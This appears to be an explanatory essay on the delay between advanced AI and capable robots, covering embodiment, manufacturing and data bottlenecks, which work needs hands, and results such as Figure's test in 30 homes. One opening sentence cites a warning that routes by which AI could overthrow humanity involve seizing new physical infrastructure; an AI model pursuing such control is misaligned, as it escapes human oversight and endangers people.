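# The delay between strong AI and capable robots

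## What is the delay between strong AI and capable robots?

The robotics lag is the time between AI being able to do a kind of work in principle and enough machines doing that work in practice. For work done entirely on a computer, the lag can be short, because anyone with the software and the chips to run it can use it. Plumbing, harvesting, nursing and building power stations also require machines that can see, reach, grip and lift. The length of the lag matters because military power, employment and material abundance all depend on how much gets built (Binder, *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, 2026). It also matters for safety. In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar warn that many of the routes by which AI could overthrow humanity involve control of new physical infrastructure.

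In late 2026, AI was far better at intellectual work than at physical work. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers dating from 1859, which he had found working with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof-checkers. AI was also improving quickly at software tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an AI agent's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, at which the agent is predicted to succeed half the time. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025.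 In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the best public models at up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks.

No robot system can yet reliably do a whole load of laundry, from carrying the basket to ironing the shirts, according to the roboticist Wai-keung Fung in The Conversation's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026). Yet at a robot games in Beijing the same year, a robot called Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, almost a second faster than Usain Bolt's record. Household robots have made some progress. Shen and Du (2026), in *China's first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials*, describe one that heated chicken and served breakfast in under eight minutes, though in a model apartment, and the first hundred of these robots have gone into home testing. A San Francisco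 company is investing in humanoids for a cleaning service, according to Frandino (2026) in *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?*. But Newman (2026), in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, notes that robotics has no equivalent of ChatGPT that ordinary people can try, and that a demonstration video may show the one success in a hundred attempts.

METR didn't design its measure for physical tasks like laundry, so the comparison is a little unfair. Folding a shirt takes a person less than a minute, so it would count as trivial on a scale based on how long tasks take people. The scale is uneven even within software. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between two-minute and thirty-minute tasks, then climbs steadily. A 27-hour horizon in software therefore gives no direct estimate of what an AI could do with robotic hands.

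### Two meanings of "needing a body"

People who say that AI needs a body may mean either of two things. The embodiment hypothesis, an old position in cognitive science and robotics, is that intelligence itself depends on having a body, so a mind that has never pushed or dropped anything will not properly understand the world. A much more modest claim is that an AI needs machinery to act on the world, however intelligent it is. For example, an AI without a body might know exactly how to replace a boiler but be unable to do the work itself.

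One argument for the embodiment hypothesis is that language models learn mainly from text. Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can't Survive in the Real World* compares them to people who have read every book about sailing but never left dry land. The article also cites an estimate by Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, that a four-year-old has taken in about fifty times as much data as the largest language models. On this view, more text will not close the gap because it is the wrong kind of data.

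A bodiless system that helps prove the Riemann hypothesis is hard to reconcile with the strong form of that view. A defender can reply that mathematics is the field where a body should matter least, and that the models learned from words and pictures made by people who did have bodies. Giving a general model control of a robot is a better test. *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test at Apple. The researchers gave general AI models camera images, the ability to write code and direct control of a robot arm, but no training on the tasks and no ready-made grasping skills. The arm succeeded in 104 of 108 real trials, compared with 49 and 30 for two models trained specifically for robot control. In simulation, replacing an older general model with a newer one in the same set-up raised the success rate from 35% to 83%.

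A good deal of physical competence seems to come from general reasoning, at least for moving objects around on a table with a two-fingered gripper. The trials are weaker evidence about skills that depend on fast reactions or fine touch. The arm was also slow, taking 280 seconds on average for a successful trial, with three-quarters of that time spent waiting for the model to reason. The strong embodiment hypothesis still looks mistaken. Robotics would lag even if the hypothesis were entirely false, because the lag comes from the need for machinery.

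### The machines, and when the clock starts

Embodiment, in the practical sense, means giving an AI system sensors and machinery through which it can act in the physical world. The basic component is the actuator, a part that turns energy into motion or force, such as the motor in a joint. Writers on AI also use the word loosely for any machine an AI can move, such as a crane. An industrial robot arm is a jointed arm, usually fixed in place, that carries a tool and traditionally repeats programmed motions. A humanoid robot has a roughly human shape, which lets it work in places and with tools made for people.

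Teleoperation, in which a person controls a robot from a distance, dates to the late 1940s, when operators began handling radioactive material with remote manipulators. People have since used it to build underwater structures and perform surgery. Binder argues from this history, and from half a century of precise and powerful industrial arms, that hardware is not the bottleneck, because machines already do skilled physical work under competent control. This is good evidence about what is physically possible but weaker evidence about cost, since Binder also says that teleoperation was economical only where a person could not be present.

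Teleoperation also complicates the question of when the lag begins. Many discussions measure it from the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Definitions of AGI vary, but a useful one here, close to Binder's, is AI that can do essentially all the work a person can do remotely, at a competitive cost. Driving a robot from another room is remote work, so this definition, taken literally, implies that AGI could control robots about as well as a human operator can from the start. Any delay that followed would have causes other than control. Binder reaches a similar conclusion by arguing that remote jobs such as mechanical engineering and animation, taken together, require real-time control, spatial reasoning and physical prediction, and that a system that has mastered those skills has what it needs to run machinery.

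People might well call an AI AGI even if it couldn't control a robot well. It could, for example, design an excellent gearbox but react too slowly to catch a slipping sleeve. So if one forecaster expects capable robots two years after AGI and another expects them six years after, they may disagree only about whether the definition of AGI includes robot control.

### Five parts of the lag

The lag has five parts. The first is control, which means getting an AI to drive a machine well enough to do the job, including noticing and recovering from mistakes. The second is the body. Some robot hands match the human hand on a single attribute, such as the number of ways the joints can bend, but Newman finds none that matches its combination of flexibility, sensitivity, strength and reliability. The third is manufacturing enough machines, which takes factories and parts. The fourth is integration,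 the engineering that makes a robot work in a particular workplace, with its own tooling, programming and safety arrangements. The fifth is permission and trust, because regulators, insurers, employers and householders all have to accept the machine. They have some reason for caution. Scientific American quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks advising people in 2025 to stay at least three metres from a full-size walking robot.

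In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks divides the path from idea to use into four time scales and blames many wild predictions on people jumping between them, though they differ greatly in length. The first, from a new research idea to a solid laboratory demonstration, takes ten to twenty years by his estimate. Applied to robots, this means that a video of a humanoid folding a towel is evidence about control, and perhaps about the body, but gives almost no information about the other three parts.

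Adding up separate estimates for each part overstates the delay, because several parts can proceed at the same time. For example, suppose AI becomes able in principle to run hospital laundries, and the remaining work takes the times below, all of which are invented.

| Part | Invented duration | Cannot start until |
|---|---|---|
| Control (C) | 2 years | (starts at once) |
| Body (B) | 3 years | (starts at once) |
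| Manufacturing (M) | 4 years | the body is ready |
| Integration (I) | 2 years | control and body are ready |
| Permission and trust (P) | 3 years | the first sites are running |

The durations add up to 14 years, but the hospitals wait only 8. Engineers work on control and the body side by side, so both are ready after year 3. From there one chain runs through integration and permission and ends in year 8, while another runs through manufacturing and ends in year 7. The delay is the longer of the two:

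delay = max( max(C, B) + I + P, B + M ) = max( 3 + 2 + 3, 3 + 4 ) = 8 years

The longest chain, which project managers call the critical path, determines the total delay. A breakthrough that cut control from two years to nothing would save no time, because the body would still take three. Cutting permission from three years to one would save only one year, because the manufacturing chain would then be the longest. Manufacturing is the slowest single part in the table, but it isn't on the critical path. If control took six years, the total delay would grow to 11.

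Starting work early can also shorten the delay. Companies are designing humanoids now, before AI can do most of the jobs they have in mind. If the laundry robot's body were finished on the day the AI became capable, the delay in the example would fall from 8 years to 7. Finishing the body three years earlier saves only one year because integration then has to wait for control.

Real projects are messier than the table. A firm can equip a factory before the design is final, at the risk of building the wrong robot, and machines already at work produce data that improves control. The number of machines that counts as "enough" also depends on the use. A few hundred arms might transform a field of laboratory research, while taking over a country's warehouse work could require far more, so the lag can vary widely between uses of the same technology.

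### Why physical work should come second

In what they describe as a rough research note, Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to automate cognitive tasks before physical ones, for three reasons. Cognitive tasks are less wide-ranging, especially in key areas such as AI research. Far more data exists on how people do them. Cognitive tasks are also entirely virtual, so they avoid real-world frictions.

The point about range is convincing for AI research, which consists largely of writing code and running experiments. It is less convincing for cognitive work as a whole, which includes jobs as varied as law, accountancy and film animation. Millions of robots already work on factory floors, where, as Fung notes in The Conversation, managers can arrange for parts to arrive in predictable positions. The delay is in physical work in places that nobody has arranged in this way. *Active Real-World Factor-Based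 Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) lists some of the things that vary between such places, including the camera's viewpoint, the wording of the instruction, the starting position of each object and the height of the table.

Far less training data exists for physical work than for office work. Office work produces documents and meeting notes, and could be screen-recorded, but plumbing leaves no record of joint angles and grip forces. Videos of people at work are not enough, according to the Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg, quoted in Scientific American, because they do not give the detailed motions. Developers therefore pay people to teleoperate robots and record the result, or they train in simulation, which can run thousands of times faster than real time but misses details of friction, soft materials and lighting. One shared collection, Open X-Embodiment, contains more than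 a million recorded movements from 22 types of robot. Models trained on such recordings remain fragile. In *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026), a test of common sense in handling objects, none of the robot control models succeeded more than 30% of the time on any task.

The shortage of robot data is also the reason for the delay that recent work has weakened most. Bagherieh and colleagues connected general models to a robot arm, and the models needed no demonstrations. If their approach can be made fast and extends to jobs harder than tabletop ones, the shortage will matter much less than Forethought supposed in 2025.

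The argument that the physical world slows robots down is harder to dismiss. A software agent can rerun a crashed program in seconds at almost no cost, but a robot that breaks a plate can't undo the damage. Robots also have to handle bolts that stick, fabric that slips, and children who may run into the kitchen halfway through a job.

Davidson and Hadshar also argue that automation by AI software would spread faster than automation by robots once each has begun. A developer can run millions of copies of a powerful AI system as soon as it is trained. Someone who perfected a humanoid robot tomorrow would need years to produce millions of them, and a complex factory takes longer to build than an AI system takes to train. The underlying technologies also improve at different rates. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the computation a dollar buys doubles about every two years and that the efficiency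 of AI algorithms doubles every year or less, which together amount to a doubling about every eight months. They guess that robot technology takes between one and four years to double.

Even a robot's software is harder to copy than a chatbot. A folding skill learned by a fixed arm with overhead cameras will not run unchanged on a humanoid, which has different joints and must balance while it reaches. Identical robots can share what they learn, so this will be less of a problem if a few designs dominate.

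The copying argument is the strongest of the four, because even with perfect AI control software, the machines would still have to be built. Binder accepts this, although he thinks that AGI would bring capable robots with it and set off an industrial explosion (rapid growth in production once machines can make more machines without human labour). He writes that if AGI arrived today, the factories and machines needed to automate production would not yet exist, and the economy's overall output would take several years to double.

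## Which work needs a body?

Robots would not have to take over every task people do today, even in heavy industry. In July 2026 Binder examined the jobs an economy of machines would need in order to keep building more machines. Only about a third of the tasks in those jobs require moving around or using one's hands.

### Heavy industry, task by task

Binder used input-output tables, in which a government records what every industry buys from every other, to decide which jobs belong in such an economy. The US tables cover 402 industries and date from 2017, the latest year available. Tracing the purchases behind a product such as a robot arm shows which industries it depends on. The arm's maker buys motors, the motor factory buys copper wire, the wire mill buys electricity and refined copper, and so on back to the mine. All these industries have to be in the economy, but hairdressing doesn't,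 because nobody along the chain buys haircuts to make motors.

Binder kept today's production methods and replaced the human workers with equivalent robots and computer chips. The remaining economy is mostly construction, machinery, electrical equipment, computers and other heavy industry, while consumer goods and most services almost disappear. He then split the remaining occupations into activities using O*NET, a US government database that describes what people in each occupation do, and weighted each activity by the number of people who perform it. The last three rows of the table come from multiplying the manual third of the work by his estimate of each row's share of it.

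| Kind of task | Share of the tasks |
|---|---|
| Unnecessary, or possible to do remotely | about 53% |
| Operating machines such as cars and cranes | 6% |
| Looking, measuring and reading instruments | 8% |
| Manual work in factories | about 16.5% |
| Manual work outdoors | about 10.5% |
| Manual maintenance and repair | about 6% |

The remote tasks are mostly the data collection, paperwork and coordination that keep a plant running. An AI could do them from a data centre.

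For machine operation, the crane or truck already serves as the body. It needs sensors and an AI that can send the control signals a human operator would. Much of the work of looking and measuring needs even less. Engineers can install a camera or gauge where a worker used to make rounds, and a small drone or four-legged robot can take the readings that require moving around.

### Why repair is harder than assembly

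About half of the manual work is in factories, 32% is outdoors, and 18% is maintenance and repair. Each category is generally harder to automate than the one before it because the designers control less of the situation.

Automation has gone furthest in factories because engineers can arrange almost everything there in advance, and some plants run with nobody inside. But people still pick parts out of jumbled bins, pack goods of different shapes and handle anything floppy, such as a wiring harness, the bundle of cables that runs through a car. Machines can cut, strip, splice and tape the wires, but no machine routes a whole harness.

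Outdoors, the designers can still choose what to build, but not the weather, and they have only some choice about the ground. The machines have to travel to the work and survive mud and rain. The remaining manual jobs include joining buried pipes, tying steel reinforcing bars and catching a beam hanging from a crane so that someone can bolt it in place. Binder thinks machines could do most of this, since the pieces are large and the work is coarse. Some of it may well be easier than routing a wiring harness, so the order of difficulty holds only on average.

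A repair worker has to find an unexpected fault, reach it past whatever is in the way, and sometimes undo a fastener inside a cabinet by touch alone. Binder expects automation to lag longest in work done by touch alone, partly because today's grippers have almost no sense of touch.

Redesign can remove some of the difficulty. In aviation and data centres, technicians already pull out failed modules and send them to a workshop, which turns a cramped repair into a simple swap followed by work on a bench. New factories could also have cable runs that a machine can reach and connectors that align themselves. Binder guesses that a few per cent of the tasks would prove impossible if he had to automate everything at once with today's technology. A larger share would be possible but awkward, because the equipment was built for human hands.

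Repair is more important than its small share suggests. A factory that automates everything except repair will stop when something breaks, unless people are there to fix it. But the factory could afford to keep those people if they made up only a few per cent of the workforce it had before automation.

### How far to trust the shares

Binder sorted the tasks by judgement. He did not grade the construction tasks one by one, though he says that would be the rigorous way to settle whether machines could do them. He also assigned whole occupations to the factory, outdoor and repair classes, so a factory worker who spends an hour a day fixing a conveyor counts entirely as a factory worker.

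Another weakness is that the weighting counts how many people perform an activity, not how long they spend on it. A welder may weld for seven hours a day and fill in one form, yet the two activities could carry similar weight. If manual activities tend to take up more of the day than paperwork does, the manual share of working time is higher than 33%.

Tasks are also easier to separate in a database than at work. An electrician reads a drawing, looks for the fault and then reaches into the cabinet. Under Binder's categories, only the last task needs hands, but something with a camera must also be at the cabinet to look for the fault. Halving the number of tasks therefore doesn't necessarily halve the number of bodies needed.

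The data also come from American industry in 2017. The manual share would presumably be larger in a country that does more assembly by hand and smaller in a new factory built for robots. I would treat one-third as a rough estimate of the share of work that needs hands, which is enough to rule out both "almost none" and "nearly all".

### Nursing, cooking and other work for people

Binder leaves out waiters, doctors, babysitters and carers for the elderly because a machine economy can grow without them. That is reasonable for estimating how fast industry could expand, but many people who wonder when robots will arrive are thinking of housework or of who will look after their parents.

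Sartor, Seamans and Thompson (2026), in *How exposed is work to robotics*, cover a much wider range of work, with scores for 774 US occupations. They scored abilities rather than tasks. They listed 16 robot capabilities, such as grasping and moving over rough ground, and had a language model rate how closely each one relates to each of 52 human abilities, such as manual dexterity. Adding up the ratings for an ability gives its relatedness to robotics, R. An occupation's exposure, before the scores are put on a standard scale, is the weighted average

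exposure = Σ(R × w) / Σw

where the weight w reflects how important the ability is in that occupation and how much of it the job demands. Suppose, with invented numbers, that dexterity has an R of 8 and speaking has an R of 2. A job that gives dexterity a weight of 0.6 and speaking 0.2 scores (4.8 + 0.4) / 0.8 = 6.5. Swapping the weights brings the score down to 3.5.

Construction, farming, transport and factory production score high, and university teaching scores low. Thirteen of the twenty highest-scoring occupations consist of driving vehicles or running heavy machines, including pile-drivers, cranes, buses and airliners. So a high score doesn't always mean the work needs a new robot. For example, an AI with a pilot's judgement could fly an airliner through a connection to the controls, without a humanoid in the cockpit.

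Sartor and colleagues describe their scores as an upper bound because the scores ignore cost, regulation and whether any current robot can do the work. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) instead considers how difficult tasks are for AI, and scores 19,000 O*NET tasks on their exposure to it. The index builds on Moravec's paradox, the observation that reasoning is often easier for machines than the movement and perception that people manage without thinking. Tasks score as more exposed if, for example, there is plenty of data about them and they depend little on know-how that is hard to put into words. Management and science score highest, and maintenance, agriculture and construction score lowest.

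Construction is near the top of one ranking and near the bottom of the other. The rankings are consistent if AI software alone can hardly affect construction work but capable robots would change it a great deal. Neither index gives the share of all work that needs a body, as Binder's figure of a third does for heavy industry.

Care work shows why that third shouldn't be applied to the whole economy. An AI could write a nurse's notes and check for dangerous combinations of drugs without being in the room, but someone still has to turn the patient over in bed. Home care has the untidy surroundings of outdoor work and the tight spaces of repair work. It also involves a person who may be frail or frightened and may move at the wrong moment.

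Redesign also helps less in care, because an engineer can give a pump a connector that suits a robot's gripper but can't do the same for a patient's arm. Tilting beds and larger bathrooms would still make some tasks easier. Cooking is easier to redesign in a central kitchen, which a company can lay out like a factory to prepare thousands of meals, than in someone's home, where a robot has to cope with whatever is in the fridge. People may also prefer a human for some jobs however good robots become, and Binder gives babysitting as an example.

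### Science needs experiments

Binder's machine economy also leaves out research, since factories can multiply using existing designs. But how much of science can be done on a computer matters to anyone hoping that AI will produce new medicines or better batteries.

Nearly all mathematics can be done without a body. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (DeBardeleben, 2026) gives the example of a public table of record-sized networks. Each entry is the largest known network in which every point has at most a certain number of links and no two points are more than a certain number of steps apart. A computer can propose a network and check it immediately. The table's log lists 192 new records in 2026 up to 7 October, affecting 80 of the 126 entries. The log is incomplete for earlier years and does not prove that AI caused the burst, but the timing is consistent with that explanation.

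Most sciences can't work like this. AI may get better at choosing which experiment to run and at interpreting the result, but as DeBardeleben points out, a model can't use a measurement that no one has made. Someone has to prepare the specimen, pass a safety review and wait for time on the instrument, and the measurements needed to support an answer can take weeks.

Scientists already seem to be running into this limit. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists, who reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, by Hall, reports that around 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years towards later stages such as experiments and data collection. Hall notes that the scientists came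 from online panels, which may have attracted heavy users of AI. The answers are also the scientists' own impressions, and a backlog can grow because ideas have become easier to produce, even if few are worth testing.

Scientists seem to use AI mostly at their desks. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied 1,819 academic scientists and found that reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's scientific messages to ChatGPT.

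Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) includes a model of how much physical work could limit scientific output. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that researchers in biology, chemistry and materials science spend about 40% of their time on physical work. The model predicts that if AI did everything else, those fields would produce three to four times as much for the same budget, and the most computational fields 15 to 16 times as much. The model relies on many assumptions and doesn't fully count the cost of equipment and materials.

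Simple arithmetic shows why the physical part matters so much. If a fraction p of a project's time is physical and AI makes the rest s times faster, the whole project speeds up by

speed-up = 1 / (p + (1 − p) / s)

With p at 0.4, making the desk work ten times faster gives a speed-up of about 2.2, and making it infinitely fast gives only 2.5. But if robots also halved the physical time, making the desk work ten times faster would give about 3.8. The calculation assumes that tasks happen one after another and the number of experiments stays the same. Anthropic's estimate is higher than 2.5, presumably because its model uses other assumptions about costs and how tasks combine.

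AI may well reduce the number of experiments needed. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) argues that even where experiments limit the pace of research, AI can improve the design of the next experiment by comparing earlier results with competing hypotheses. This could save a lot in drug research, for example.

### From an idea to a medicine

Many modern drugs are proteins that attach to a particular target in the body. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* reports that the company's models designed such proteins, called binders, for 15 targets and succeeded against 14. Between 22% and 35% of the individual designs attached to their target. This work has historically taken a specialist weeks or months per target.

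Better design reduces the number of proteins a laboratory has to make and test. If each design has a 22% chance of binding to its target, independently of the others, a laboratory that tests ten has a 92% chance of finding at least one that binds. If the chance were 1%, it would have to test almost 250 designs to do as well. The exact numbers would differ for real designs, which aren't independent because some targets are harder than others.

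The computing is also quick. In Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026), the models had a budget of up to $10,000 per target, enough for roughly 2,500 hours on a single high-end AI chip. A hundred chips could do that much computing in about a day. The table shows, in simplified form, the steps that take a binder from there to patients.

| Step | Hands | Instruments | Waiting |
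|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a target from existing evidence | No | No | Little |
| Design the binders | No | No | About a day of computing |
| Make the proteins | Yes | Yes | For cells to grow and produce them |
| Measure whether they bind | Some | Yes | Usually little |
| Test them in cells and animals | Yes | Yes | For effects and side effects to appear |
| Manufacture doses for people | Yes | Yes | For batches to grow and pass checks |
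| Run trials in patients | Yes | Yes | Often years, including reviews by regulators |

An AI without a body can do the first two steps and help plan and analyse the rest. The choice of target still depends on experiments people have already done. A protein that binds is still far from being a medicine, because it may fail to help patients or harm them.

Robots could take over some of the manual steps. Automated laboratories already do some chemistry, but the Stanford data scientist James Zou told Hall that experiments involving animals are much harder to automate. Robots would do little to shorten the waits, because cells grow at their own pace and a trial that follows patients for two years takes at least two years. But with enough robots, a company could prepare and test many more candidates at once, so more drugs might reach patients each year even if each still took many years to develop.

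## How well can AI control a robot?

AI can now control a humanoid robot well enough to complete a household chore in an unfamiliar home a little over half the time, if it has trained for that chore elsewhere. This rate comes from a test that Figure, an American maker of humanoids, ran in 30 rented homes and published in September 2026. Robots do better at narrower jobs, such as folding one garment at a time, and have only begun to manage tasks they weren't trained for.

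### From a camera image to a movement

A robot foundation model is a large neural network, trained on many tasks, that turns camera images and instructions such as "fold the towel" into robot movements.

1. The model receives the latest camera images, the current angle of each joint and the instruction.
2. A large, slow network interprets the scene. It works out which object is the towel and what should happen next, and passes the result on as a list of numbers.
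3. A smaller, faster network combines those numbers with newer images and joint angles. It outputs a short sequence of target positions for the joints.
4. The motors move the joints towards the targets. The cameras and joint sensors pick up what happened, and the faster network starts again from there.

If the towel slips, the model bases its next movements on the towel's new position. Nobody has to write a rule about slipping, but the model will respond well only if its training included something similar.

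The robot has two networks so that it can react quickly. Curiosity's *Figure Helix (Figure 02)* reports that in Helix, the model Figure released in February 2025, the slower network has about 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and interprets the scene seven to nine times a second. The faster one has only 80 million and sends 200 commands a second to the arms, torso, head and fingers, so each interpretation guides 22 to 29 commands. If the robot waited for the larger network before every movement, it would react only about eight times a second, and a dropped cup could fall nearly eight centimetres between reactions. When two robots work together, according to Figure's *Helix*, the faster network adjusts to the partner's movements while the slower one keeps track of the goal.

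Walking needs an even faster layer. Helix 02, a later version that also controls the legs, has a third network that sends commands to the actuators 1,000 times a second, as Alex Knowledge Base's *Introducing Helix 02* describes. This network handles balance and contact and replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code, according to Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*.

Other companies divide the work similarly. Physical Intelligence, an American start-up, built its π0.7 model from a 4-billion-parameter Google language model and an 860-million-parameter network that generates the movements, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*.

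### Why robots could run before they could do laundry

In the 1980s, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults at draughts and on intelligence tests, but that nobody could give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He explained this pattern, known as Moravec's paradox, by evolution. Movement and perception have evolved over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent. People underestimate the older skills because they find them effortless.

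The paradox still holds fairly well for laundry but no longer for running. Robots learned to run and do backflips largely in simulation, where they can fall repeatedly without damage. Figure trained Helix 02's balance network with both simulated practice and more than 1,000 hours of recorded human motion, as VnExpress' *US's Figure AI humanoid robot completes longest fully autonomous task* reports.

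Simulation is much less reliable for handling objects. Goldberg (2025), in *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, explains that a grasp depends on friction and on tiny changes in the shape of the object and the gripper, which are very difficult to measure or model. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. A simulated grasp can therefore look realistic and still teach the robot a movement that fails in the real world.

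Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) argues that the biggest challenge is generalization, which means doing even a simple task correctly in a new place or with new objects. This may be harder than dexterity. A robot that folds one towel well in a laboratory could fail with a thicker towel on a lower table.

### What robots learn from

Developers teaching a robot to handle objects mostly begin with teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot through a task repeatedly while a computer records the camera images and the position of every motor. An AI model then learns from these recordings to predict the operator's next movement, a method called imitation learning. The recordings contain exactly what the model has to output, but each hour of them takes an hour of a skilled person's time and an hour of a robot's. They also contain few of the mistakes the model will later make, so it gets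 few examples of how to recover from, for example, picking up two towels at once.

Video of people at work is far easier to collect. *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data* (O’Shei, 2026) reports that the chip maker released 100,000 hours of first-person video in November 2026, from a collection of a million hours. The recordings track the head and hands continuously, so a developer can see where the hands went and translate the path for a robot arm. They don't show how hard the fingers pressed or what a particular robot's motors can do. *RDT2* describes a compromise, in which people took a hand-held device into many places and recorded more than 10,000 hours of household skills.

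More video seems to help. Researchers at NVIDIA trained models on 1,000 to 20,000 hours of it and found that each doubling of the data reduced the error in predicting human movements by a nearly constant amount.

But a model may need a lot of robot data before it can learn from video of people. *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes a test in which the robot data showed eggs being placed in cartons, but only the human videos showed how to sort them by colour. Robots learned from the human videos once their earlier training included sufficiently diverse robot data. Physical Intelligence, which ran the experiment, credits the improvement entirely to the quantity and diversity of that robot data.

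Reinforcement learning can improve a robot beyond what it learned from demonstrations. The robot tries a task and receives a score, and training makes the higher-scoring movements more likely. Because the robot experiences its own mistakes, it can learn to correct them. Physical Intelligence used this method in November 2025 to improve a model called π\*0.6. The company said its latest model could double a robot's throughput, according to The Robot Report's *Physical Intelligence raises $600M to advance robot foundation models* (2025), which shows it making espresso. But a robot that never succeeds gets little useful feedback, and someone has to clean up between attempts. Practice at making espresso also probably doesn't help much with folding towels.

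Robots already in commercial use are another source of data. Over four years, machines made by Ambi Robotics sorted more than 100 million packages and collected 22 years' worth of data. They drop a package a few times an hour, and a person steps in. Goldberg, who co-founded the company, calls this a "data flywheel" because the sorting work pays for collecting data that improve the sorting. Physical Intelligence has tried something similar in a commercial laundry. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) reports that the company's model ran a robot there without help 92% of the time, which means people helped for almost five minutes of every hour.

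Relying on working robots for data creates a circular problem, because a general-purpose robot needs varied data to learn from, and only a robot that is already general-purpose would do work varied enough to produce it. Goldberg proposes starting with narrow jobs and moving into neighbouring ones, using conventional engineering wherever the learned models aren't yet reliable.

### The 100,000-year data gap

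Goldberg's best-known estimate is that robots are 100,000 years short of data. That is how long a person would need to read or view everything that developers use to train a large vision-language model, a type of AI that handles both text and images. He takes the conversion from a post by Kevin Black of Physical Intelligence. Round numbers give a similar answer. Suppose a model trains on 15 trillion tokens (pieces of words) and a person reads 300 tokens a minute without ever stopping:

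15 trillion / 300 = 50 billion minutes ≈ 95,000 years

The largest set of teleoperated robot data that Goldberg knew of in August 2025 contained about one year of data and had taken a little less than a year to collect. At one year of data per year, matching a chatbot's training data would take 100,000 years.

Goldberg doesn't expect anyone to wait that long. The wait is the amount of data needed divided by the speed of collection, which has already increased greatly. Figure now pays people, through an app called Index, to film themselves doing chores and other work. Zhang (2026), in *机器人开始向更多人类买数据*, reports that the app was receiving about 30 minutes of video every second, or 1,800 years of video per year. The table compares this with other collections, all converted to years of non-stop recording or viewing.

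| Collection | Years | Includes robot movements? |
|---|---|---|
| Training data of a large vision-language model | about 100,000 | No |
| Videos on YouTube | about 35,000 | No |
| Index, per year at its August 2026 rate | about 1,800 | No |
| NVIDIA's video of people | about 114 | No |
| Ambi's package-sorting robots | 22 | Yes |
| Largest teleoperation set, August 2025 | about 1 | Yes |

At that rate, Index alone would reach 100,000 years of data in 56 years, and much sooner if the rate kept growing. But the big collections record people, not robots. Goldberg complained that almost no data combine video with a robot's motor commands, and the last column shows that this is still largely true.

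Training data is also limited by a lack of variety. On average, a thousand hours of Index video covers 373 tasks in 116 places, which probably makes it far more useful than a thousand hours filmed in one kitchen. Yao Maoqing, who runs a Chinese company that supplies such data, told Zhang that the market has too much video of people folding clothes. Developers now want plumbing, car repair and hairdressing. Some customers are asking for ten million hours of data, whereas many in the industry were working with around 10,000 in early 2025.

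Robots may also need much less data than chatbots did. Index had been running for less than five months when Figure published its test in the 30 homes. Even if Index had received video at its September rate from the first day, it would have held less than 900 years of video, under 1% of Goldberg's 100,000 years. This was enough for a robot to complete about half its attempts at three chores, though that is weak evidence of how much data a robot would need for every chore. Models such as π0.7 also start from a language model, so they don't have to learn what a towel is from robot data. The general models in Apple's tabletop test needed no demonstrations.

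Roboticists disagree partly about method. The Robot Report describes a heated debate over whether to collect more data or rely on conventional engineering. Goldberg accepts that models trained on enough data will eventually win, and disagrees with the optimists mainly about when. In a January 2026 interview (Goldberg and Euchner, 2026, *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap*), he still described a massive shortage of data, above all for handling objects.

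The 100,000-year figure is close to useless as a forecast, because it assumes that robots need as much data as chatbots and that nobody collects it any faster. It better describes a shortage of data that video doesn't record, such as how hard people grip things, which would remain missing even if a million people were filmed at work.

### Thirty unfamiliar homes

Figure's test is unusually informative because the company published its failures. By contrast, when it showed Helix 02 emptying and refilling a dishwasher in 61 actions over four minutes, it gave no error rate and didn't say how many attempts the video took, as The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* points out.

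Figure tested its new model, Helix 2.5, in rented San Francisco Bay Area homes that its robots had never entered (Park, 2026, *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델*). Figure first trained the model on Index video. It then trained a separate version for each of three chores, using data from other places, and kept each version unchanged across all 30 homes. The toys, towels and bedding used in the test were also absent from the chore data. Figure uses "zero-shot" to mean that the homes and objects were new, although the robot had already been trained on chores such as making a bed.

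Staff scattered the toys, crumpled the towels and pulled the beds apart before each attempt. To pass, the robot had to put all 13 to 15 toys in a basket, fold four towels and put them in a basket, or spread the duvet and place both pillows correctly, depending on the task. An attempt counted as a failure if the robot only partly finished the job or if a person had to step in for safety.

| Chore | Without Index training | With Index training |
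|---|---|---|
| Folding towels | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Tidying toys | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Making the bed | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| All three | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

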